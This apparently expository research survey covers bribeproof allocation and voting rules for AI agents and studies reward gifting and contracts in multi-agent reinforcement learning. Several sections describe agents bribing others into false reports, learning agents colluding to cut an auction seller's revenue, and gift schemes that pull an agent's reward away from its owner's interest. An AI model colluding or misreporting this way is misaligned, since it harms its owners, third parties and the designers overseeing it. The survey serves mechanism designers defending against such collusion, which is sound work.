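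A designer who only needs to prevent bribes between pairs of agents has more rules to choose from. In an example similar to one by Massó and Neme, agent 1 loses one hour from a lie, agents 2 and 3 gain 0.75 hours each, and agent 4 loses 0.5. Agents 2 and 3 can compensate agent 1 only by combining their gains.

A limit on how much several agents may hold together can make even a very robust rule fail. *Individual incentives and uniform gains under symmetric constraints* (Chen, 2026) studies an extension of the uniform rule to such limits. The extended rule starts from an equal split and moves every agent towards its ideal share by amounts as equal as the limits allow. No group can gain by lying together, provided its members don't pass shares to each other afterwards.

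Suppose four agents with ideals of 10, 15, 35 and 40 hours divide 100 hours, and no two of them may hold more than 66 together. The rule moves each agent 8 hours from the equal split of 25 toward its ideal, which gives 17, 17, 33 and 33. Agent 1 now has more hours than it wants, and agent 3 has fewer. If agent 1 passes 2 hours to agent 3, both are better off, but agents 3 and 4 now hold 68 hours together. This exceeds the limit even though nobody lied, because the limit applied only to the official division.

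### An agent with enough hours is cheap to bribe

The deal in which agent 1 reports 6 instead of 2 is a serious problem even though the definition excludes it. Agent 1 loses nothing, agent 3 gains an hour, and agent 2 ends up an hour short of its ideal. Massó and Neme point out that the uniform rule is no longer bribeproof if a bribed agent may merely break even. In their example, three agents divide 12 hours. Two want everything and the third wants nothing, so the honest shares are 6, 6 and 0. If the third agent claims to want everything too, each gets 4. It can then give its 4 hours to one of the others, which ends up with 8 instead of 6.

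Agent 1 may turn down a deal that doesn't benefit it. But it loses so little by cooperating that almost any other reward would be enough, such as a single token or a small favour. It might also help without a reward if it has the same owner as agent 3.

Rules in which agents choose in a fixed order resist these deals. Each agent takes its ideal amount if enough is left, and the last one gets the remainder. When an agent goes short, everyone after it gets nothing, and later agents' reports can't affect earlier ones. So a lie can't take hours from an outsider to satisfy a member of the group. Massó and Neme conjecture that only these rules resist bribes even when the bribed agents merely break even. A designer who wants that much protection may therefore have to let some agents choose first, even if the order is unfair.

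Hours on a later day can also serve as the extra reward. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies agents that contribute computing resources to a shared pool in every round and draw on it as their needs vary. Static max-min fairness, a standard rule for such pools, divides each round's resources without regard to earlier rounds. When contributions are equal and resources are scarce, it gives the same shares as the uniform rule. It is efficient and strategy-proof in this setting, and no agent does worse than if it had kept its own contribution.

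Zahedi and Freeman use an example to show that an agent can lend resources and never get them back. Three agents each contribute one unit per round for three rounds. Agents 1 and 2 need 2 units in every round, while agent 3 needs nothing in the first two rounds and 6 units in the last. Agents 1 and 2 receive 1.5 units each in the first two rounds, and all three agents receive 1 unit each in the last. Over the three rounds, agents 1 and 2 get 4 units each and agent 3 gets 1.

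The same example allows a profitable bribe. Agent 3 can claim to need one unit in each of the first two rounds and pass both units to agent 1. Agent 1 can then give back half a unit in the last round.

| Agent | Units received if all are honest | Units received after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

If agent 1 keeps its promise, both parties strictly gain and agent 2 loses. So a rule that resists bribes within one round can fail when agents meet again. Giving lenders priority in later rounds would give agent 3 less reason to make such a deal. But Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule with their version of this priority can also be efficient, strategy-proof and independent of the agents' identities.

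### How much compute does an agent want?

Agents can usually leave spare GPU-hours idle, so the assumption of no free disposal is often false for compute. An agent that needs 5 hours and pays nothing for extra ones values 5, 7 and 12 hours equally, so its preferences have a flat top instead of a single peak.

The uniform rule still works well when agents are indifferent between some amounts. Wakayama extends it to all convex preferences, under which, of any three amounts, the middle one is never worse than both of the others. An agent can therefore have several equally good favorite amounts, or be indifferent between less preferred ones. When hours are scarce, the extended rule gives each agent the smallest amount that fully satisfies it, up to a common limit. It remains bribeproof and treats equals equally.

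Preferences with a dip in the middle are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent pays for each hour it gets, and has a small job that takes 2 hours and a valuable large one that takes 8. With 5 hours, it can do only the small job and has to pay for 3 hours it can't use, so it likes 5 less than either 2 or 8. If two such agents split 10 hours equally, one can pass 3 hours to the other and both are better off. Wakayama proves that if agents may have any single-peaked preferences, and even one kind of non-convex preference (one with a dip) is also possible, no rule that has to work for every total amount is both bribeproof and fair to equals.

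Such thresholds cause problems even without bribes. *Non-obvious manipulability in division problems with general preferences* (Arribillaga and Bonifacio, 2025) assumes only that each agent has a single best amount. It shows that no efficient and strategy-proof rule can then guarantee every agent a share it likes at least as much as an equal split.

Some evidence suggests that a model can have too much compute for a single problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that reasoning models begin to overthink at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks designed to reveal the problem, but models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

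But an agent that has thought long enough about one problem can move on to the next. If it has a long queue of useful work and isn't charged for compute, it probably wants every hour it can get. If all three agents want all 12 hours, the uniform rule gives each of them 4, as it does whenever each wants at least 4. The uniform rule is therefore constant on a domain where every agent wants at least an equal share, and the designer could split the hours equally without asking for reports.

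The uniform rule is useful when some agents want less than an equal share and the others can use what they leave. That may be common on a shared cluster where demand comes in bursts. But the agents that want less are also the ones that can overstate their needs without making themselves worse off.

### When agents can also pay in tokens

Suppose the ideals are 2, 8 and 9, so the shares are 2, 5 and 5, and agents can now pay each other in tokens as well as hours. An extra hour is worth 3 tokens to agent 3 and 1 token to agent 2. Agent 3 can pay agent 2 two tokens to report 4 instead of 8. The shares become 2, 4 and 6, and each party gains the equivalent of one token. The rule is therefore no longer bribeproof, but the bribe hurts nobody, since agent 2 could have sold agent 3 an hour with the same result.

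Agent 3 can spend less by paying agent 1 half a token to report 6. The official shares are then 4, 4 and 4, and agent 1 passes two of its hours to agent 3. The agents again end up with 2, 4 and 6 hours, but agent 2 gets nothing for the hour it loses. Agent 2 would have asked for more than 1 token, while agent 1 will accept any payment above zero. A briber that can choose will therefore tend to choose the deal that harms a third agent.

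Schummer's theorem also covers the division of private goods, so a cleverer rule is unlikely to solve this. On the domains it covers, a bribeproof rule cannot let one agent's report affect another's payoff when agents can pay each other in money. All 12 hours must go to someone, so if one agent's share falls, another's must rise, and the division can therefore depend very little on the reports.

The designer could try to divide the tokens too, by applying the uniform rule to each resource separately. Suppose two agents want all of both resources, but one cares mainly about hours and the other mainly about tokens. The rule gives each agent half of each resource, and both would be better off if they traded some hours for tokens. *Pareto-undominated strategy-proof rules in economies with multidimensional single-peaked preferences* (Bonifacio, 2025) shows that with several goods, no rule can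 be strategy-proof and efficient and also treat equals equally when agents can have any preferences that are single-peaked in each good. A rule that resists bribes by groups of any size, paid in any of those goods, must be both strategy-proof and efficient, so it can't treat equals equally.

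## What happens when learning agents can give each other reward?

Compute and tokens are useful to an agent because it can do something with them, whereas reward changes how the agent learns to behave. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour so that actions that led to higher rewards become more likely. Researchers have given agents several ways to add to each other's rewards, mostly to help them cooperate, but an agent could use the same methods to bribe another to make a false report.

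The effect of these gifts on bribeproofness depends mainly on how much reward the giver loses. If the giver loses nothing, even the median rule and the halfway payment fail. If the giver loses as much as the receiver gains, reward works much like money in Schummer's model, as long as the agents learn well enough to respond to it.

### A payment that works only through learning

An agent can't save reward and spend it later. A gift of reward changes what an agent does only by changing what it learns, so it has no effect on an agent that has stopped learning. But a habit learned because of gifts can continue after the gifts stop.

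A training program can also raise one agent's reward without lowering any other agent's, whereas a dollar paid to one agent comes from another. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that research on gifting treats gifts as numbers in a reward signal, not as transfers of resources that agents need for their tasks.

A developer chooses rewards to get a task done, but an agent's total reward also includes gifts, so it may not reflect what the agent's owner wants. We can apply Schummer's theorem by treating this total as the agent's payoff, but an agent that gains by this measure may be doing its task worse.

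### Gifts without conditions

Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, added a gift to the list of actions an agent can take. They compared three versions:

- With zero-sum gifts, an agent can give as often as it likes but loses as much reward as it gives.
- With a fixed budget, an agent can give a set amount in each episode (one run of the game) at no cost to itself. It can't keep any of the budget as its own reward.
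- With a replenishable budget, giving is also free, but an agent earns its budget by collecting rewards from the game.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) still uses the first two versions, but lets an agent give a gift and take an ordinary action in the same step.

Lupu and Precup tested gifting in a game called Harvest, in which ten agents collect apples worth 1 each. Apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch stripped bare stays empty for the rest of the episode. Agents can also fire a beam that removes others from the game for 25 steps. The game split each gift of 1 among all the agents in range. The fixed budget was 40 per episode, and the replenishable budget grew by 1 for every two apples collected.

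Without gifts, the agents overharvested badly from about episode 1,500 to episode 3,500 of training. Neither kind of budget prevented this. With zero-sum gifts, the agents' performance dipped only briefly, and they reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

Lupu and Precup think these agents partly used gifts to encourage restraint, but they also describe an effect of accidental gifts. Agents in training take some actions at random, so they sometimes lost reward by accidentally giving gifts to agents in range. They seem to have learned to prevent this by removing the others with the beam, so they were already good at aiming it when they needed it to limit the harvest. Gifting fell close to zero in all three versions.

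Zero-sum gifts would fade because an agent that gives reward away loses it at once, and the receiver doesn't have to do anything in return. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell note in *Get It in Writing* (2022) that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. At best it may help agents reach the better of several equilibria, which is how *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) uses it. An agent that wants to buy a report therefore has to make the reward depend on the report.

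### Learning what to reward

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, built agents that do this. An ordinary learner has trouble discovering that gifts work, because the receiver changes its behaviour only after it has learned from them, usually in a later episode. The method, called LIO, takes this delay into account:

1. The agents play an episode, and each giver rewards the others according to what they do.
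2. Each receiver updates its behaviour, using its reward from the game plus the gifts.
3. The agents play again with their new behaviour.
4. Each giver works out how its gifts changed the others' behaviour, and how that changed its own reward from the game. It then adjusts its gifts to increase that reward.

The last step requires the giver to know or estimate how the others learn.

In one test, two agents must escape from a room. One has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point of reward, so that the other can leave and gain 10. Ordinary learners never escaped. Learners that could give rewards as an ordinary action succeeded in only some runs. Over 20 runs, LIO agents came close to the best possible total of 9, because the agent that left learned to reward the one that pulled the lever. In Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if someone cleans a river, one LIO agent learned to clean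 while the other collected apples and rewarded it.

These games are social dilemmas, in which agents that each pursue their own reward all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Yang and colleagues' version, two agents get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. Two LIO agents learned to cooperate, but a LIO agent playing an ordinary learner rewarded the learner for cooperating while defecting itself.

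The ordinary learner then got −3 from the game, compared with the −2 it would have got if both had defected. The gifts made up for this in its training signal, and in this test the giver lost no reward by making them. An owner who cares only about the learner's result in the original game has lost 1 and received nothing of value. The learner also can't refuse the gifts. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how to prevent this kind of exploitation is an open question.

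### Contracts that any agent can refuse

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree on reward transfers before they play. One agent proposes a contract that sets how much reward will pass between the agents, depending on what happens in the game. The contract takes effect only if every agent accepts it, and it then binds them all. Agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes the reward they receive. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) also uses contracts that only transfer reward, because contracts that dictate actions can be harder to write and enforce.

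In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose any agent that defects must transfer 1.5 to the other.

| Agents' choices | Rewards without the contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| First cooperates, second defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better for each agent whatever the other does. Both expect −2 without the contract and −1 with it, so both accept.

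Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes the proposal and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats has the highest possible total reward. The proposer must leave the others with at least what they would get by refusing, but it can take the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible. The outcome is efficient but can be very unfair. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could also demand a signing fee of 1, which would leave it with 0 and the other agent with −2. If several agents can make proposals, efficiency is no longer guaranteed, because an agent may act to improve its bargaining position before another agent makes a proposal.

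The experiments tested contracts in five games with 2, 4 and 8 agents. In one, an ambulance is stuck behind cars that are about to merge. Each step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1, so the cars have little reason to let it pass. With contracts, the ambulance could give cars reward for staying behind it, and the total reward was much higher than when the agents trained separately. In the harder games, the agents had to practise under random contracts before learning which ones to propose and accept.

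### When the stakes change

A gift large enough to change behaviour in one game may be too small in another. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*. In one earlier method, MATE, agents exchange tokens worth 1, just enough to sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. If all the payoffs double, the tokens need to be worth 2.

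DRIVE sets the amount of reward agents exchange by comparing their rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with the difference between its own average reward and the reward it received, and both adjust their rewards by that difference. If one agent keeps defecting while the other cooperates, they swap rewards, so the defector ends up with −3 and the cooperator with 0.

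With more than two agents, these exchanges can increase the agents' total reward. Suppose one agent gets 0 by exploiting two others that get −3 each, and only the exploiter sends out its reward. The other two each reply with −3. The exploiter applies only the lowest reply, so it loses 3, but each of the others gains 3.

Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in games with 2, 4 and 12 agents, while the rewards grew, shrank, jumped or fluctuated during training. DRIVE kept the agents cooperating, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE's results got much worse in nearly every case. LIO still worked despite the changes in a four-agent game but did much worse in the others.

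However, DRIVE depends on agents replying honestly. Altmann and colleagues note that an agent could send a false difference and impose an undeserved penalty on another. An agent that can be bribed to misreport its preferences could presumably be bribed to misreport the difference too.

### What a free gift can buy

These schemes differ widely in what giving costs.

| Scheme | Cost to the giver per unit given | Limit on giving |
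|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum gifts | 1 | None |
| Fixed budget in Harvest | 0 | 40 per episode |
| Replenishable budget in Harvest | 0 | Half a unit per apple collected |
| LIO in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 0 | 3 per step |
| LIO in Cleanup | 0.0001 | 2 per step |
| Formal contracts | 1 | Set by the range of contracts allowed |

Schummer assumes that the payer loses what it pays. To see what happens if it doesn't, we can remove the cost from his two conditions. Agent j can then bribe agent i to lie if there is a gift g for which both of these hold:

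uᵢ(θ′) + g > uᵢ(θ)

uⱼ(θ′) > uⱼ(θ)

If gifts have no limit, a large enough g always satisfies the first condition. A bribe therefore works whenever i's false report would help j, no matter how much it would hurt i.

A bribeproof rule must then make j's payoff independent of i's report. Suppose j gets 5 when i reports type t and 3 when i reports type t′. If i's true type is t′, j will pay i to report t. Since i could be either type, the two payoffs must be equal.

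Schummer's second and third theorems reach the same conclusion for money, but only on connected domains. With free gifts, we can compare any two types directly, so the result holds on every domain, even one with only two types. This rules out the special rules that resist bribes in money:

- Under the median rule with ideal budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the middle agent loses 0.1 by reporting 0.6. The agent with an ideal of 0.8 can give it 0.2 and keep its own gain of 0.1.
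- Under the halfway payment, an agent with a cost of 2 earns 1 from a task that pays 3. A rival with the same cost can give it 2 to report a cost of 4, then do the task and earn 1.

The rule for the two offices with air conditioners survives, because neither agent's report affects the other's payoff.

In the three-agent vote, agent 2 could now buy agent 3's vote with a gift of 1, although agent 3 loses 0.9 if A wins. Agents 2 and 3 could also compete for agent 1's vote. Each could outbid the other forever without giving up any of its own reward, so the result would depend on who made the last offer rather than who cared more.

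Limiting free gifts doesn't help on a connected domain, at least under the conditions of Schummer's first theorem. If two types are close enough together, an agent of one type loses less than the limit by reporting the other, so agent j's payoff must be the same for both reports. A path of such small steps connects any two types, so j's payoff must be constant along it. For example, if agents can give only 0.01 for free, the middle agent in the budget vote can still sell a report of 0.505. The proof doesn't need smooth preferences, so the kink that protects the median rule from bribes in money doesn't protect it here.

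A limit on gifts can help when types are far apart. Under the halfway payment with costs of 2 and 4, an agent loses 1 by telling a lie that changes whether it works. A free gift of 0.6 from a single briber wouldn't cover that loss, but gifts from two bribers could.

LIO's small charge in Cleanup makes little difference. The charge is 0.0001 per unit given, so the exchange rate λ is 10,000. If the scheme allowed it, an agent that stood to gain 0.1 from a lie could give up to 1,000 units before the charge cancelled its gain.

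### When the giver pays in full

When gifts and contracts are zero-sum, the receiver gains exactly what the giver loses. Schummer's original theorem then applies to the extent that agents act to maximise their total reward, and the median rule and the halfway payment are again bribeproof under the same conditions as before.

Learning agents maximise reward only roughly. An agent learns that lying earns it more reward by lying and receiving the reward, perhaps many times, so it may never learn this in a decision that happens only once. Simple learners may therefore miss many profitable bribes, but this is weak protection, because one agent that plans its gifts as LIO does could teach the others to lie.

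Even simple learners respond to payments if someone else has designed the offer. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) studies users who set a payment policy for their agents and then leave the agents to learn. The agents can use any method that, in the long run, does at least as well on average as always taking the best single action.

Suppose learning agents that can pay each other take part in repeated second-price auctions. The agent with the highest value offers the others a tiny payment whenever they bid zero. They would lose the auction anyway, so they give up nothing by bidding zero, and they learn to do it. The highest-value agent also commits to making a large payment if it bids anything except its true value, which keeps its bidding stable. After an early learning phase, the seller's revenue falls to zero.

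In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, collusion is only partial. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, then without payments between the bidders, the seller earns 0.5 and the bidders gain 0.5 and 0. The first bidder's best strategy is to pay the second 0.25 whenever the second bids zero. The bidders' gains then rise to 0.5625 and 0.25, which leaves at most 0.1875 for the seller. In a simulation of 100,000 auctions with these values, the agents' bids closely matched the theory.

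### Repairing a dilemma or buying a decision

The agent that pays another to clean the river and the bidder that pays its rivals to bid zero both make other agents take account of effects on the payer that they would otherwise ignore. Kolumbus and colleagues find that in games with only two players, payments leave neither player worse off, because no third party is affected. In the auctions, though, the deal also affects the seller, who has no say in it.

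A five-agent vote in *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) shows how much it matters whether everyone affected has a say. Option B wins unless all five agents vote for A.

| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 17 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 |

Agent 5 gains 8 from A, and the others lose a total of 4. Agent 5 can promise to cover their losses if A wins, and everyone can then vote for A. Kavner proves that when every agent has a veto and promises are binding, there is always a stable set of payments under which the option with the highest total value wins.

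Now suppose A is worth only 5 to agent 5, so B has the higher total. Agent 5 gains only 2 from A and can't afford to compensate everyone, so B wins. But under majority voting, agent 5 needs only two other votes, which it can get by paying 0.1 to agent 2 and 1.1 to agent 3. A then wins and agent 5 is 0.8 better off, while agents 1 and 4 lose a total of 3.

Agents 1 and 4 have enough at stake to outbid agent 5, if they hear about the deal in time. Kavner shows that under a broad class of voting rules, any outcome with less than the highest total is unstable if everyone can join the bargaining, because the whole group could agree on something better. But unless everyone has a veto, there may be no stable agreement.

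Having a vote isn't enough if one agent can make binding promises without the other's consent. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) uses a version of the game of Chicken. If player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If player 1 goes straight and player 2 swerves, they get 2 and 0, respectively. If both go straight, each loses 10. The first two outcomes are stable.

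Player 1 can promise player 2 a payment of 20 if player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight. Player 1 will then always go straight, so player 2 has to swerve. Player 1 gets 2 and never pays, and the players' total falls from 3 to 2. Geffner and colleagues show that agents can avoid most such losses by making promises in small steps and continuing only if everyone agrees.

Even a veto gives less protection when agents can reward each other without giving up any reward of their own. In the vote where A is worth 5 to agent 5, suppose agent 5 can give each of the others a reward of 3 in this way. All five agents then get more reward if A wins, so they all accept it, even though A is worth 2 less in total than B. Unless the added rewards are worth something to the agents' owners, the owners of agents 1, 3 and 4 are worse off.

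## Must agents know each other's preferences and keep their promises?

A briber can profit without knowing exactly what the other agent wants, and often only the briber's own promise has to be binding. Schummer's condition, however, assumes that the two agents know each other's types and both keep their word. Schummer calls this complete trust the planner's worst-case scenario. Some rules become safer when agents know less or can't rely on each other. But promises that depend on what other agents do can make bribery cheaper than Schummer's condition suggests.

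### A bribed agent can pretend to need the bribe

In the earlier VCG example, option A is worth −0.1 to agent 1, 0.8 to agent 2 and −0.9 to agent 3. Agent 3 avoids a charge of 0.7 by paying agent 1 a bribe of 0.1 to report −0.9. Suppose agents 1 and 3 don't know each other's types, so they agree on a plan that covers every case. Each submits its type to the plan. If agent 1 submits −0.1 and agent 3 submits −0.9, agent 1 reports −0.9 to the mechanism and receives 0.1 from agent 3. In all other cases, both report honestly and neither pays the other.

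The plan fails if A is really worth −0.9 to agent 1. Agent 1 would report −0.9 even without a bribe, and agent 3 would owe no charge. If agent 1 claims under the plan that its value is −0.1, it collects 0.1 from agent 3 for the report it was going to make anyway. Schummer uses this kind of cheating to explain why a rule can fail his condition and still resist bribery by agents that don't know each other's types.

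Crémer (1996), in *Manipulation by Coalition Under Asymmetric Information*, studied such plans for decisions with two outcomes. A plan can tell both agents what to report and how much to pay each other, but it works only if neither agent can gain by misreporting its preferences to the plan. According to Schummer, Crémer found that under some VCG-type mechanisms, no pair of agents has a plan that works. Every VCG-type mechanism can be manipulated by some group of three, but two of the three can always manipulate the group's plan.

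The usual VCG charges fail Crémer's test. In Green and Laffont's example with values of −3, +1 and +1, the two supporters can agree that whenever both say they want the project, each will report +3, or its true value if that is higher. They then get the project without a charge. If either says it doesn't want the project, both report their true values. Neither has a reason to mislead the other, since an agent that opposes the project would only hurt itself by claiming to want it, and a supporter gains nothing by hiding its support. Neither needs to know how much the other values the project. A mechanism that resists pairs must therefore use a different formula for the charges.

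### When it pays to gamble

Crémer's plans have to work for every combination of types, but a briber may settle for an offer that is profitable on average. Suppose agent 3 thinks agent 1's value is equally likely to be −0.1 or −0.9, and offers it 0.1 to report −0.9 in either case. Agent 3 saves 0.7 if the value is −0.1, and nothing if it is −0.9, because agent 1 would have reported that anyway. Since agent 3 pays the 0.1 in both cases, it gains 0.25 on average.

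Under majority voting, the same kind of gamble can fail. Suppose agent 1's value for A is equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1, and agent 2 offers it 0.2 to vote for A. Agent 1 accepts whenever its value is above −0.2, which happens 60% of the time, but it would have voted for A without payment 50% of the time. The offer therefore changes the outcome in only 10% of cases. On average, agent 2 gains 0.08 from these changes and pays 0.12.

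No other offer is profitable either. An offer of p changes the vote with probability p/2, so it is worth 0.4p to agent 2 but costs at least 0.5p on average. Agent 3 has 0.9 at stake, so the same offer is worth 0.45p to it, which is still less than the cost. When the agents knew each other's types, one of these two could profitably bribe agent 1 in 85% of cases, but if they know only the range of agent 1's values, a simple offer is never profitable.

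This protection is easily lost. If agent 2 learns only that agent 1 prefers B, it no longer risks paying for a vote it would have got for nothing. It can then offer 0.4, which agent 1 accepts 40% of the time, for an average gain of 0.16. An agent with more than 1 at stake would make an offer even without this information.

Auctions are easier to manipulate because even a bidder that is going to lose can sell a lower bid, which reduces the price the winner pays. Eső and Schummer (2002), in *Bribing and Signalling in Second Price Auctions*, study two bidders that know only their own values. Before the auction, bidder 1 can offer bidder 2 a bribe to bid zero. In their first model, the size of the bribe is fixed, so bidder 1 can only choose whether to offer it.

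Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the bribe is 0.32. Eső and Schummer's conditions then give an equilibrium in which bidder 1 offers the bribe if its value is at least 0.4, and bidder 2 always accepts. Bidder 2 can infer from the offer that bidder 1's value is between 0.4 and 1. Even if bidder 2's own value is 1, refusing would mean paying 0.7 on average and gaining only 0.3, which is less than the bribe.

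The bribe works even though neither bidder knows the other's value. The seller's average revenue falls from 0.33 to 0.07, and in 18% of auctions, the item goes to the bidder that values it less.

There is also an equilibrium without bribes, but it requires bidder 2 to treat an unexpected offer as a sign that bidder 1's value is close to zero, and so to refuse unless bidder 2's own value is low too. This belief is strange because a bidder whose value is below 0.32 would lose money by paying 0.32 for the item. Eső and Schummer show that this equilibrium fails under several standard restrictions on what bidders may believe.

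If bidder 1 can choose the size of the bribe, the equilibrium that Eső and Schummer find most plausible also involves bribes. When bidder 1's value is below some threshold, the size of the offer reveals it. Bidder 1 offers the same amount for all values above the threshold, and bidder 2 always accepts that amount.

### When agents know only their neighbours

An agent may know the types of some agents but not others. Schummer notes that his results then apply to the effect of an agent's report on those who know its type. If an agent can recognise another's type only within some range, the results apply within that range. A designer could in principle let an agent's report affect only those who don't know its type. This is impossible in a vote, because every report can affect everyone, and one agent who knows another's type is enough to make a bribe.

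*Coalitional Manipulation on Networks* (Ju, 2004) examines a related problem in which agents can make deals only along the links of a network. A rule divides a resource according to agents' claims, such as the debts a bankrupt firm owes them. Any group whose members are linked, directly or through one another, can move claims among themselves and compensate each other with side payments. The results don't carry over directly to Schummer's bribes, because these agents move claims rather than misreport preferences, but they show how much the pattern of contacts can matter.

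Suppose three agents, each with a claim of 1, divide 9 GPU-hours. Agent 2 can make deals with agents 1 and 3, but agents 1 and 3 have no contact with each other. One rule of the kind Ju describes gives agent 3 the square of its own claim, gives agents 2 and 3 together the square of their combined claim, and gives agent 1 the rest.

| Claims of agents 1, 2 and 3 | Hours for agents 1, 2 and 3 | Total for agents 1 and 3 |
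|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 5, 3, 1 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 8, 1, 0 | 8 |

Agents 1 and 2 can't gain by moving claims between them, because agent 3's share depends only on its own claim. Agents 2 and 3 can't gain either, because their total depends only on their combined claim. But if agent 3 could pass its claim to agent 1, as in the second row, the two would gain 2 hours at agent 2's expense, so the rule is safe only if agents 1 and 3 can't move claims between them.

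Ju proves that this extra freedom disappears if no single agent's removal would split the network. On a ring, for example, the only rules that resist manipulation are those that would resist it if every agent could deal with every other. Tree-shaped networks, which have no loops, allow many more rules. However, if an agent with no claim must receive nothing, most of these extra rules disappear, and only networks that form a single line still allow any. Cho and Ju (2016), in *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks*, find a similar divide when colluding agents share their resources, with an impossibility result that holds on networks with loops but not on trees.

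Software agents can usually message each other, so a designer who relies on missing links has to prevent them from forming. For example, adding one link between the two ends of a line turns it into a ring.

### Only the payer has to be bound

In the first voting example, agent 2 promised to pay 0.3 to agent 1, who promised to vote for A in return. If neither promise is binding, the deal is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each cell gives agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

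| | Agent 2 pays | Agent 2 doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 votes for A | 0.2, 0.5 | −0.1, 0.8 |
| Agent 1 votes for B | 0.3, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

Agent 1 gains 0.1 by voting for B whatever agent 2 does, and agent 2 gains 0.3 by keeping its money whatever agent 1 does. If they meet only once and care only about these payoffs, the bribe will not happen. Majority voting is then safe between these two agents, although it fails Schummer's condition.

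Making agent 2's promise binding is enough to change this. If agent 2 must pay whenever agent 1 votes for A, agent 1 compares 0.2 with 0 and votes for A, without having to promise anything. Alternatively, agent 2 can pay first if something forces agent 1 to keep its side of the deal. Eső and Schummer's auction works this way, and they argue that such a deal is fairly easy to enforce because others can often check whether a bidder took part.

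Some bribes hardly need enforcement. Under VCG, an agent can often lower another agent's charge by lying, without hurting itself. If it is paid first, it gains nothing by breaking its promise. The same is true of the agent that overstates its needs under the uniform rule, as long as its reward is something other than the hours it has to pass on. Without enforcement, these rules may be easier to manipulate than a majority vote.

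### How to buy five votes for 0.05

A briber that can make binding promises can make them depend on how everyone votes. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that this can let the briber buy a majority for almost nothing. Suppose an outsider wants a committee to approve a project that every member opposes. It promises each member a tiny amount for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive.

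Suppose there are five voters, the project needs three votes, and each voter loses 1 if it passes. The briber offers 0.01 for a yes vote and another 1 if the vote is decisive.

| Yes votes among the other four | Payoff from voting no | Bribe for voting yes | Payoff from voting yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 or 4 | −1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |

Voting yes is better by 0.01 in every row, so all five vote yes. No vote is then decisive, because the other four would pass the project anyway. The briber pays 0.05 in total, and the voters lose 5. If the briber could offer only a flat bribe for each yes vote, it would have to pay three voters slightly more than 1 each, or about 3 in total. The voters can't prevent this by talking to each other, because each still does better by voting yes.

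Schummer's condition doesn't rule out this deal. If all five voters honestly vote no, changing one vote doesn't change the outcome, so no pair of agents has a bribe worth making. The briber succeeds by turning the voters against each other. Trust between two agents is therefore not the worst case for a planner.

Conditional promises can also make bribery profitable under the median rule, even when all agents care equally about distance from their ideals. Suppose the ideals are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so honest reports give a budget of 0.5. The agent with an ideal of 0.8 offers each of the others 0.01 for reporting 0.8, plus another 0.6 if the other agent doesn't also report 0.8. Neither can lose more than 0.6 from a higher budget, so each does best by accepting, whether or not the other accepts. The budget rises to 0.8, and the briber pays a total of 0.02 for a gain of 0.3. A deal between any two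 of these agents would at best have broken even.

The briber doesn't need to know the voters' exact types either. In the committee, it only needs to know that no voter loses more than 1, and Dal Bó notes that the main results still hold when types are private. With a binding promise, the briber can therefore do without much of the knowledge that a bribe between two agents requires.

The scheme has limits, several of which Dal Bó examines:

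- If the project needs a unanimous vote, every yes vote is decisive, and the briber must pay all five voters in full.
- Voters who can make binding contracts with each other before the briber arrives can agree to punish anyone who votes yes, and so raise the price as high as they like.
- If the briber can't see who voted for what, the price in this example rises to about 3, at least when it can condition payment only on the committee's decision. Secret ballots are therefore one of a designer's main options.
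- If voters dislike casting a false vote, whatever the result, the briber has to pay for that too. With a dislike worth 0.2 to each of the five voters, the cheapest scheme costs about 1.

Voters also have to believe the offer. The briber expects to pay 0.05 but would owe 3.03 if exactly three voters said yes, so an agent with little money may struggle to make the promise credible.

### What can one AI agent know about another?

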